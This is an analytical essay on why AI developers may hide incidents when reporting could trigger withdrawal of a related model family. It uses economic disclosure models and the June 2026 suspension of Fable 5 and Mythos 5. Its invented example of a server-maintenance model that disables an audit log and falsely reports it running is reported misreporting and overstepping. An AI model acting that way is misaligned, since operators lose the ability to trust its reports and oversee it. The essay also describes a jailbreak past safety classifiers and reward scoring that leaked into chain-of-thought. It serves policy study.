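# Incentives to conceal AI incidents when disclosure could trigger mass withdrawal

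## What counts as an incident, a model family and a withdrawal

A company that trains advanced AI models usually trains a large general model at great expense, then adjusts copies of it into several products, such as one for programmers and a cheaper one for customer service. These products share strengths and can also share faults. When one behaves dangerously, the company, its customers and the government have to judge whether the others might too, and the company has most of the information they need. Disclosing it may lead to every related product being withdrawn at once, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet.

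In an invented case, a developer (here, any company that trains and offers advanced AI models) sells five models that share a base. One of them maintains servers for business customers. An engineer reading its records finds that the model switched off an audit log to finish a job faster, then reported to its operators that the log was still running. Nothing broke. The other four models have shown no such behaviour, though nobody has looked for it. An honest report might lead to all five models being switched off, and the developer must now decide whether to tell the customer whose log was disabled, a regulator, rival companies that may train their models the same way, or everyone.

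### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or user had authorised. The behaviour the engineer found counts as an incident, even though no damage followed, because nobody had authorised the model to disable the log or mislead its operators. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a working safeguard. For example, the same model might have followed its instructions exactly and issued a command that would have erased the customer's backups if a permission check had not blocked it.

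Others define an incident differently. The OECD, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard", so the disabled log would probably not count as an incident under its definition. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, also includes events that nearly caused harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) traces the disagreement to two questions, whether near misses qualify and whether harm must actually have occurred. A developer's legal duty to report depends on the definitions in the relevant statutes.

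A definition of "incident" that leaves out near misses probably leaves out most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. The ratio for AI could be quite different, but nobody can tell, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

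Wei and Heim also distinguish incidents, which are events, from flaws, which are standing conditions of a system that make incidents possible. The developer in the example has seen one incident but does not yet know which flaw produced it or whether the other four models have the same flaw.

### Why a fault in one model counts against its siblings

A model family is a set of models that share a base model or a training recipe, so a fault in one is evidence about the others. Members can be as close as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of a single model, with extra safeguards on Fable because the company offers it for general use. Looser families consist of successive versions, or of larger and smaller models with similar training.

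Models that share training can share a mistake without anyone noticing. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic generally tries to keep that software from reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well and reveals less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring software in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was a training flaw rather than an incident, and Anthropic did not know how far it had changed the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating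 inadequate processes* added that later models could partly inherit the problem if their training started from the affected models' reasoning.

OpenAI has documented a harmless case in more detail. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy", which favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, these mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without that personality, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing a model's outputs as training material, which can carry a rewarded quirk into later training. A harmful quirk could spread the same way. GPT-5.5 was already in training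 when the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

Models can also pick up traits from training material that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. For example, if one model prefers a certain animal, a second model trained on its output can learn the preference even when the output is about other subjects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined ten traits and found evidence that the effect relies on features specific to each model, so it carries over less reliably to a different one. That supports suspecting a whole family when one member has a fault. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in every condition it tested, including between two models of different sizes that could not have started from the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A shared base therefore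 raises the odds of a shared fault, but models with different bases can still share one if one model trained on the other's output.

Developers use good results from one model as evidence about others in its family. At the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model. It had earlier treated the clean records of previous models as some evidence in favour of Mythos Preview, but gave that argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger. A company that reasons this way can hardly dismiss a related model's bad behaviour as irrelevant, though it can fairly dispute how much that behaviour matters. A fault in the shared underlying model is relevant to the whole family, but a gap in one product's filter may reveal very little about a related product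 with a different filter.

Withdrawal means taking a model out of use, by the developer's choice or by order. A family-wide withdrawal takes out all the related models. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no one can reliably recall those copies, so the term fits best where a model runs on computers that the developer controls.)

In the invented case, a cautious authority has a decent argument for withdrawing all five models until somebody finds the cause, even though four of them have done nothing wrong. Suppose the deception is equally likely to come from the shared base or from extra training that only the server model received. Then either all four siblings have the fault or none does. Withdrawing two, the average number of faulty siblings, would still leave two faulty models running if the base is the cause. The argument is weaker for a sibling that could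 do little damage even with the fault. A customer-service model with no access to servers cannot switch off their logs, so restricting what it may do might be enough. Family-wide withdrawal has already happened. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) describes how the company suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users under a government order that followed a report about Fable 5 alone.

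### From the event to the response

Before anyone can act on an incident, someone has to detect it, record it, interpret it, report it inside the company and tell outsiders. Information can be lost at each step, often without bad intent.

Automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When a model has many users, some of them may notice faults its developer overlooked. When a model is used only inside the company, far fewer people can notice them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes one such model from Anthropic's August 2026 report. It is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 but not meant for wide use even internally. A fault can also go undetected because nobody ran the test that would have revealed it. In *Responsible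 Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

An investigator needs a record of what the user asked, what the model did at each step, what permissions it had and what the company decided about safeguards. Developers have a good reason to keep less than this, even though nobody can use a deleted log to establish whether a model lied. Logs contain customers' private information, and researchers have shown that removing names does not always protect the people concerned.

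Interpretation leaves more room for judgement. The engineer in the example could file her discovery as a logging bug or as deception of the operators, and her choice will largely determine how far up the company it is reported. AI developers have no common scheme for sorting such alerts by seriousness. Even a careful company can misjudge an early sign. After GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin", did not consider it especially alarming, and found the cause only months and several models later.

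Somebody inside the company must then decide how hard to look. According to Anthropic's April 2026 description of its own practice, staff post strange behaviour on an internal message channel and weigh various factors in deciding how much effort to spend investigating it. They are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. An investigation might "possibly" lead to public communication. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it also means that what outsiders hear depends first on what the company chooses to investigate.

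Once an incident becomes public, outsiders have little information against which to check the account. Redwood Research praised Anthropic for how openly it reported the chain-of-thought error, and criticised the processes that had let it recur. But Redwood could only "wildly speculate" about what had happened inside the company to cause the error.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, cautions that requiring reports does not by itself create the capacity to act on them. A developer can also respond to an incident with a quiet patch, which means removing a fault without telling users or authorities that it existed. This may protect future customers, but it leaves earlier customers, and anyone who trained a model the same way,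 unaware of the fault.

The developer controls most of this sequence because it holds the logs and the weights and employs the people who understand them. Cloud providers and companies that build products on a model also see part of what happens, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single organisation sees all the signs. A customer with its own records might have noticed that its audit log had stopped recording, but it could not have found out whether the other four models would behave the same way. That would have required testing models it may never have used and knowing how the developer trained them.

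### Whom a disclosure reaches, and what a developer may keep back

Asking only whether the developer disclosed an incident is too coarse, because a disclosure can go to four audiences. Affected parties, such as the customer with the disabled log, need dates and details to check their own systems. Regulators need to know enough about the cause to assess the model's siblings. Other developers need a technical account so they can test their own models for the same fault. The public needs far less detail, but it needs some account to judge the company's safety claims and how the regulator handled them.

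A developer can disclose an incident to one of these audiences without disclosing it to the others. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share certain safety information with each other, including ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. A developer could therefore warn its main competitors about a fault without telling its customers or regulator. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing details of how a company builds its models only with government, and sharing information about risks, harms and remedies with government, other participating developers and independent experts.

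Concealment means keeping an incident, or its seriousness, from those who would act on it, whether by silence, delay, a narrow account or mild wording. Withholding information is not always concealment. A company may lawfully protect trade secrets and customers' data, and publishing a working method of attack would help attackers. Anthropic redacted parts of its April 2026 risk report, citing misuse and commercial sensitivity, but committed to showing the redacted text to internal reviewers and some external ones and asking them whether the redactions were appropriate. This kind of arrangement keeps information from the public while letting people who did not make the redactions object to them.

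Delay is harder to judge because a developer can have good reasons to wait. Finding out why a model misbehaved takes time, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines assume the analysis is finished. If the incident involves a security flaw, disclosure may also alert attackers before the flaw is fixed. Neither reason requires complete silence. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. In the invented case, the developer could tell the customer and the regulator within days that a model had disabled a log and misreported it, and leave the cause blank. If it instead said nothing while it investigated, then fixed the fault and never disclosed it, a justified delay would have become concealment. For most of that time, an outsider could not have told which of the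 two was happening.

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom manage both to teach an industry about its failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine, for example, has little reason to volunteer a report. A developer has a similar reason to stay silent if reporting could lead to a family-wide withdrawal, even one ordered purely as a precaution. The authority needs the power to stop dangerous models, but that power may discourage reports from the companies it relies on for much of its information.

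## When reporting costs a developer more than silence

A developer that has found an incident can compare the likely cost of reporting it with the likely cost of silence. Let q be the chance that a report leads to withdrawal, and L the loss if it does: missed sales, refunds, customers who leave for a rival and stay there. Let R be the other costs of reporting, mainly penalties and bad press. On average a report costs

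qL + R

Silence is free if nobody ever finds out. Let p be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, through a customer's records, say, or a leak. Let q′ be the chance of withdrawal in that case and F the penalty for having hidden the incident. The fault may also go on doing damage in the meantime, and the developer will pay for some of it, for example by losing lawsuits. Call its expected share of that later harm H. Silence then costs

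p(q′L + F) + H

A developer that cared only about money would report whenever qL + R was the smaller sum. Real companies care about other things too, and some people in them would report at a loss. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much honesty costs the developer and which parts of that cost a regulator could change. H is deliberately limited to harm the developer pays for, so it excludes harm to people who never sue or never learn what hurt them.

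### One model and a whole family

In this invented example, q is 0.3, p is 0.2, q′ is 0.6, R is 0.2 and F is 1, with amounts in billions of dollars. H is zero for now, as if the developer had already fixed the fault quietly. A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and meet set conditions. Here it removes R entirely.

| At stake | Safe harbour | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
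|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (L = 1) | No | 0.5 | 0.32 | Silence |
| One model (L = 1) | Yes | 0.3 | 0.32 | Reporting |
| Model family (L = 6) | No | 2.0 | 0.92 | Silence |
| Model family (L = 6) | Yes | 1.8 | 0.92 | Silence |

If one model is at stake, the safe harbour makes reporting cost the developer less than silence. If a family of models is at stake, the safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting by the same 0.2 billion, but without it reporting costs over 1 billion more than silence, so silence still costs less.

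Some algebra shows why. Reporting pays when qL + R is less than p(q′L + F) + H. Collecting the terms that contain L gives

(q − pq′)L < pF + H − R

If the fines and the later harm do not grow with the size of the family, the right-hand side is fixed, while the left-hand side grows with L whenever q is larger than pq′. In the example with the safe harbour, the condition is 0.18L < 0.2, so reporting costs less than silence only if the loss from withdrawal is below about 1.1 billion. When L is very large, the fixed sum hardly matters, and reporting costs less only if it is less likely than silence to lead to withdrawal (q < pq′). In the example, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.12, so no waiver or fixed fine can make reporting cost less than silence once the family is valuable enough.

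A fine could still make reporting worthwhile if it grew with L. For the family, even with the safe harbour, F would have to rise from 1 billion to more than 5.4 billion, which is 90% of the loss from withdrawal. Fines for failing to disclose can be far smaller. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, mention an American law that lets the authorities fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to post the results of a drug trial, or up to $3.65 million over a full year.

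The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the loss is real, but a single case isn't enough to estimate q, the probability that disclosure triggers withdrawal. The developer's decision depends on its own guess at q, and one dramatic withdrawal could lead developers across the industry to raise their estimates.

The same sums help to explain less obvious forms of concealment. A quiet patch lowers H, because the fault stops doing damage, and probably lowers p too. This removes the most common reason for reporting, that the fault will cause trouble later, while a report costs as much as before. Delay can save money when L is about to shrink. If a new family on a different base will soon take over most of the customers, reducing L from 6 to 1, a report made after the changeover costs 0.5 instead of 2.0. A developer that fully intends to report could therefore save up to 1.5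 billion by waiting, less the expected cost of the story coming out first. Mild wording can lower q. If a bland description cut the chance of withdrawal from 0.3 to 0.1, reporting the family's fault would cost 0.8, slightly less than silence, although the fuller story might still emerge.

### What waiving a penalty can achieve

Economists made much of the case for leniency towards people who report their own violations well before anyone applied it to AI. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch offenders only some of the time. They found two advantages. The authorities save money because they need not track down people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

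A party that risks only a fine pays pF on average if it stays silent, so an authority that charges reporters slightly less than pF gives it a reason to come forward. This discount barely weakens deterrence, because anyone deciding whether to break the rule still faces about the same expected fine. In the invented example, R and pF are both 0.2, so a developer with no withdrawal to fear would be indifferent between reporting and silence, and any discount would lead it to report.

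Withdrawal weakens the incentive to report because the authority bases it on whether a model looks dangerous, rather than setting it as a penalty to influence developers, and a report is often the best evidence of danger. If the developer could lose the whole model family, R would have to be −0.88 before reporting cost no more than silence. This means the authority would have to pay the developer 880 million dollars for its report, which no legislature is likely to approve. Reporting also loses most of its benefit of certainty, since the developer exchanges a 12% chance of losing the family for a 30% chance.

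### Why silence does not give the developer away

An older argument holds that silence should not protect a developer, because outsiders can treat it as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in each closed box, up to 100, and may withhold information but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore gains by stating the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first, which makes buyers think less of those still silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on down.

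Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, where an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm and its regulator. The regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the firm withholds only what would hurt it, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

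If this worked for AI incidents, a developer with a minor incident would report it quickly so that the regulator didn't suspect a major one. Staying silent would immediately risk withdrawal, even if the incident never became known. But the argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check the number afterwards at no cost. Milgrom pointed out that his regulator must be able to detect that the firm is withholding something, which amounts to checking the claim "I have reported everything I know." A developer could hardly prove that claim about millions of conversations without opening all its logs, and even then someone reading them would have to recognise an incident.

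Milgrom also analysed a case in which the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. A small regulator facing thousands of test results is in much the same position as the buyer.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of this research, treats the lack of unravelling as something to be explained. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye offers the explanation that best fits AI incidents. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), he asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move their company's share price without changing its earnings. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) describes the mechanism that grew out of that work. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent seller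 is hiding something or has nothing to disclose, and a seller with nothing to disclose cannot prove it. Sellers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for sellers with no news.

Developers that hide a serious incident are hard to distinguish from those that have found none. Suppose that one developer in ten finds a serious incident in a given year and that none of them reports it. A regulator should then put the chance that any silent developer is hiding an incident at 10%. If half of those with an incident do report it, the chance falls to about 5% for each developer that stays silent, so reporting by some makes the silence of the others less suspicious. A regulator that assumed every silent developer was hiding an incident and withdrew its products would be wrong at least nine times in ten, and each of those mistakes would remove useful products.

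Sellers in these models disclose any news that is better than a cutoff and suppress the rest. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that writes frankly about small faults and keeps quiet about serious ones. OpenAI's long account of its models' goblins is what one would expect from either an honest company or a company with a cutoff, so readers can't use it to tell which kind of company wrote it.

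Tougher penalties do not reliably solve this. In the 2015 model, an investigator sometimes catches a seller who withheld information, and the seller must then compensate the buyer. Over a wide range of cases, higher compensation leads sellers to disclose less often. Buyers who expect to be repaid if they were deceived will pay more for a product sold without disclosure, which makes silence more profitable. The published version, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), finds that a higher chance of being caught can have the same effect. These results hold only while the expected compensation is smaller than what the seller gains by hiding the news. They also depend on the money going to buyers, since a fine paid to the state would not make buyers willing to pay more.

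However, something similar can happen with fines. Dahm and his colleagues describe a "confidence effect" in which the public trusts a silent firm more after a capable inspector has looked and found nothing. A developer would also gain that trust if a respected regulator missed its incident.

### Reasons not to look

A developer can also avoid finding out about an incident. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product does. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad news can keep it to itself. Its silence lowers buyers' opinion of the product, but by less than the bad news would, because the firm may never have run the test. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm must reveal bad news, so the test is worth less to it and fewer firms run it. At the extreme, so few firms test that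 there is little to disclose, which defeats the purpose of the duty.

The effect can arise even when testing is free, which is the case Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Without a duty to disclose, buyers can suspect that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result. Under a well-enforced duty, silence indicates that the seller did not test, so a seller can skip the test without raising that suspicion.

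Whether a developer would take that position depends on how much a clean result is worth to it. In the model that Dahm and his colleagues use, a firm that must report everything will test only if the product would earn more on average after a test, given the odds of a good or bad result, than it would untested. A new drug probably meets this condition, since few doctors would prescribe one that nobody had tried. An AI model already in service may well not meet it, because customers are already paying full price, a clean result on one more test would add little, and a bad result could lead to the withdrawal of the whole model family.

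The invented figures can be extended to the decision whether to test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the family has a serious fault, which a test would certainly find, and that there is no safe harbour. If the developer tests and reports any fault, its expected cost is 5% of 2.0 billion, or 100 million. If it tests and keeps quiet, the expected cost is 46 million. If it never tests, the fault may still come out and bring withdrawal, but nobody can fine the developer for hiding something it did not know, so the expected cost is 36 million. Not testing is therefore the cheapest option on these numbers. H favours testing, because only a developer that has found a fault can fix it before it does more damage. A developer that expects heavy damage will test, though it may not if it expects other people to bear that damage.

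Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would be clearly right if the government could also dictate exactly how much firms must test. Their examples suggest that governments are far from able to do this. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but no heavier, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance over 30 minutes but not for poisonous smoke. A rule on AI testing would have similar gaps and would tend to miss new kinds of fault.

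Their model also leaves out the feature that matters most for model families, which is that one test bears on several products. They assume that each firm sells a different product and that the harms are unrelated, because information that affected other firms would be a "distracting issue". In a model family, a bad result does more damage than in their model, though a clean result would also reassure customers about more products. For a family already selling well, the loss from a bad result is probably larger than the gain from a clean one.

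Economists disagree about whether the loss of testing is serious enough to count against a duty to disclose. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information and that sellers should have to disclose. His later paper with Polinsky finds that either rule can be better for society, depending on how much extra good news the additional testing reveals. The answer depends largely on what the information is for. Society gains little when people spend money on information that only lets one side of a bargain learn sooner what the product is worth. News of a fault in an AI model is more useful because somebody can repair the model. Even a test whose results stay secret does some good if the developer quietly fixes the fault.

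Catching more concealment can make reporting the better choice for a developer. In the example with a family at stake and the safe harbour in place, this happens once p reaches about 0.39, roughly double its assumed value, which better inspection might achieve. But Dahm and his colleagues find that stricter enforcement discourages testing as well as reducing selective reporting, so the best policy may tolerate some concealment. In some cases a higher chance of detection does more harm than good even if it costs the authority nothing. They still treat concealment as serious, and one of their examples is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew worldwide in 2004 after a trial linked long use to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers before then.

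Liability can solve part of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell show that if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, it doesn't matter whether disclosure is compulsory, because customers know they will receive full compensation and prices reflect whatever the firm knows about the risk. Grossman's warranties work similarly. Where buyers can't check quality but can see a breakdown, a seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of one who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could promise to pay whenever its model disables a customer's log. Both arrangements raise H, but a developer may not have enough money to cover a very large accident, and the victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. Neither arrangement lowers the chance that a report leads to withdrawal.

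### A promise that is hard to keep

An authority might try to lower q directly by promising leniency toward models whose developers report. In the example, with penalties waived, q would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.15 before the developer did better by reporting the family's fault than by staying silent. But the promise is hard to keep once a report arrives, because withdrawal protects the public. If the report describes a model that deceives its operators, and the cause may lie in a base model that five other products share, an official who keeps the promise leaves all six running and will have to answer for the next incident. Most officials would break the promise, and probably should. The developer can foresee this, so it will not trust the promise much.

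A promise to waive a fine is different, because giving up the money puts nobody in immediate danger. This is probably why safe harbours usually offer relief from penalties (R), the part of the cost that matters least when a whole model family could be withdrawn.

An authority that promises not to order a withdrawal when a developer reports an incident has a reason to keep its promise, because developers would report less if it didn't. But the drop in reporting would be gradual and would involve incidents nobody hears about, while the official deciding whether to keep the promise faces a specific danger. The promise is therefore least believable for grave incidents, which developers have the most reason to hide, and most believable for mild ones, where withdrawal was unlikely anyway.

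It may be easier for the authority to promise a narrower response, in which it withdraws only the model that misbehaved and extends the order to its siblings only if tests find the same fault in them. It could keep that promise without leaving a known danger in place, provided that the tests were quick and reasonably reliable. If the developer is sure that the siblings are clean, a report puts 1 billion at risk instead of 6, and even without a safe harbour it costs 0.5 billion, against 0.92 billion for silence. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the siblings share the fault, the average loss from withdrawal is 3.5 billion, and a report costs 1.05 billion even with penalties waived, which is again more than silence. On these figures, with penalties waived, the narrower response works only if the developer puts the chance of a shared fault below about 41%, so the developers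 it persuades to report are those with the least alarming news.

The authority could instead penalise concealment more heavily, for example by always withdrawing the whole family when it discovered a concealed incident, so that q′ was 1. Because the chance of discovery is only one in five, silence would then cost 1.4 billion, still less than the 1.8 billion for reporting under a safe harbour. The threat would also be hard to carry out, because the developer might have fixed the fault by the time the incident came to light. Switching off six working products would then punish their customers without making anyone safer.

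### Leniency and prevention

Fear of withdrawal also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, and a lower q weakens that reason. How much it weakens depends on what the developer would have done without the leniency.

The developer in the example faces a family-wide withdrawal and would stay silent, so an incident costs it the 0.92 billion cost of silence rather than the 2.0 billion cost of reporting. Safeguards that cut its yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 5% would therefore be worth 46 million a year to it. The authority can lower the cost of reporting to just under 0.92 billion and lose almost nothing in prevention, because an incident would still cost the developer nearly as much as before. If the authority goes further and cuts q to 0.1 with penalties waived, an incident costs 0.6 billion and the same safeguards are worth only 30 million a year.

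Another developer, with many customers who keep careful records, might face a 60% chance that a concealed incident comes out. Silence would cost it 2.76 billion, so it would report even without leniency, at a cost of 2.0 billion, and the safeguards would be worth 100 million a year to it. If the authority offers it the same leniency, bringing the cost of a report down to 0.92 billion, the value of the safeguards falls to 46 million. The authority would gain no extra report from this developer and would more than halve the developer's incentive to be careful. It would like to be lenient only with companies that would otherwise hide their incidents, but it has no good way to identify them, and every company would have reason to claim to be one.

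Courts could restore some of the lost incentive to be careful by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Rules could also do so by requiring particular safeguards whether or not an incident has occurred. Either would let the authority soften its response to reports without relying on fear of withdrawal to keep developers careful. Both need someone outside the company who can judge what went wrong or what good safeguards look like.

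### People inside the company

The person who finds an incident is rarely the one who decides whether the developer reports it, but she faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the engineer who discovered the disabled log will get a $100,000 bonus only if the server model stays in service, and she thinks calling the episode deception has an even chance of ending the project. Using that word then costs her $50,000 on average, and colleagues whose work also depends on the model would resent her. If she files it as a logging bug, she loses something only if someone rereads the records, and even then she can say it was an honest judgement.

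Her manager faces a similar choice about what to pass upwards. At each level someone can soften the account a little without lying, so the report that reaches the executives may describe nothing worth disclosing, even when disclosure would benefit the company. A safe harbour for the company does not change this, because it waives penalties that the engineer would never have faced.

Staff can also raise p by blowing the whistle. Dahm and his colleagues note that the American False Claims Act gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money the government recovers. A reward like that could easily outweigh the engineer's bonus, but it could also lead a company that fears exposure to let fewer people see its logs.

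## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide under a US government order. The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The withdrawal gave other developers evidence about whether news of a fault in one model can force a company to withdraw related models too.

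### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

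A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Anthropic warned at the launch that no developer could yet rule out jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But CNAS points out that Anthropic's documentation described a jailbreak that Britain's AI Security Institute built within hours for single exchanges and extended within days to longer tasks.

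Amazon's researchers had their result by Thursday 11 June, and the government acted the next day. A source at Anthropic told the news site Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also includes an official's different account of that day. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

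The order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic would need a licence before any of them could use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The legal basis was weak enough that few developers could have predicted the order from published rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model's weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's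 export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and were not legally required to.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer it to organisations on an approved list, without requiring a licence for foreign employees at those organisations or at Anthropic, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

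### How the finding reached the government

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the bypass first. The fullest account of what followed is *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article that relies here on two sources familiar with Amazon. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him.

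Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share the report. Axios also reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called that evening or the next morning. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), likewise describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. President Trump approved the decision, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

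None of these accounts mentions Anthropic itself telling the government about the finding. Anthropic had little time to do so, since Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

About two weeks before Amazon called, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls because, according to the White House, a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation, a telecoms firm, without needing the threat (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Amazon's report therefore probably triggered a decision that part of the government already favoured.

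### Why both models fell

The reported bypass concerned the safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5, so on its own it was a reason to restrict only Fable 5.

Officials seem to have been more worried about the underlying model. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, even a small gap in them could look serious. That explains the restriction on Fable, but not why approved security teams also lost access to Mythos. The earlier dispute over who could use Mythos is a more likely reason for that, though the order gave no specific grounds.

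Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, although Amazon's researchers had tested one of them, Claude Opus, alongside Fable and Mythos. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable. The government therefore withdrew a model whose safeguards the report did not concern, even though it did not withdraw several others that could do what the report described. This suggests to developers that the size of a withdrawal may depend more on how capable the shared model is than on how far the fault extends.

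### The dispute over the Amazon report

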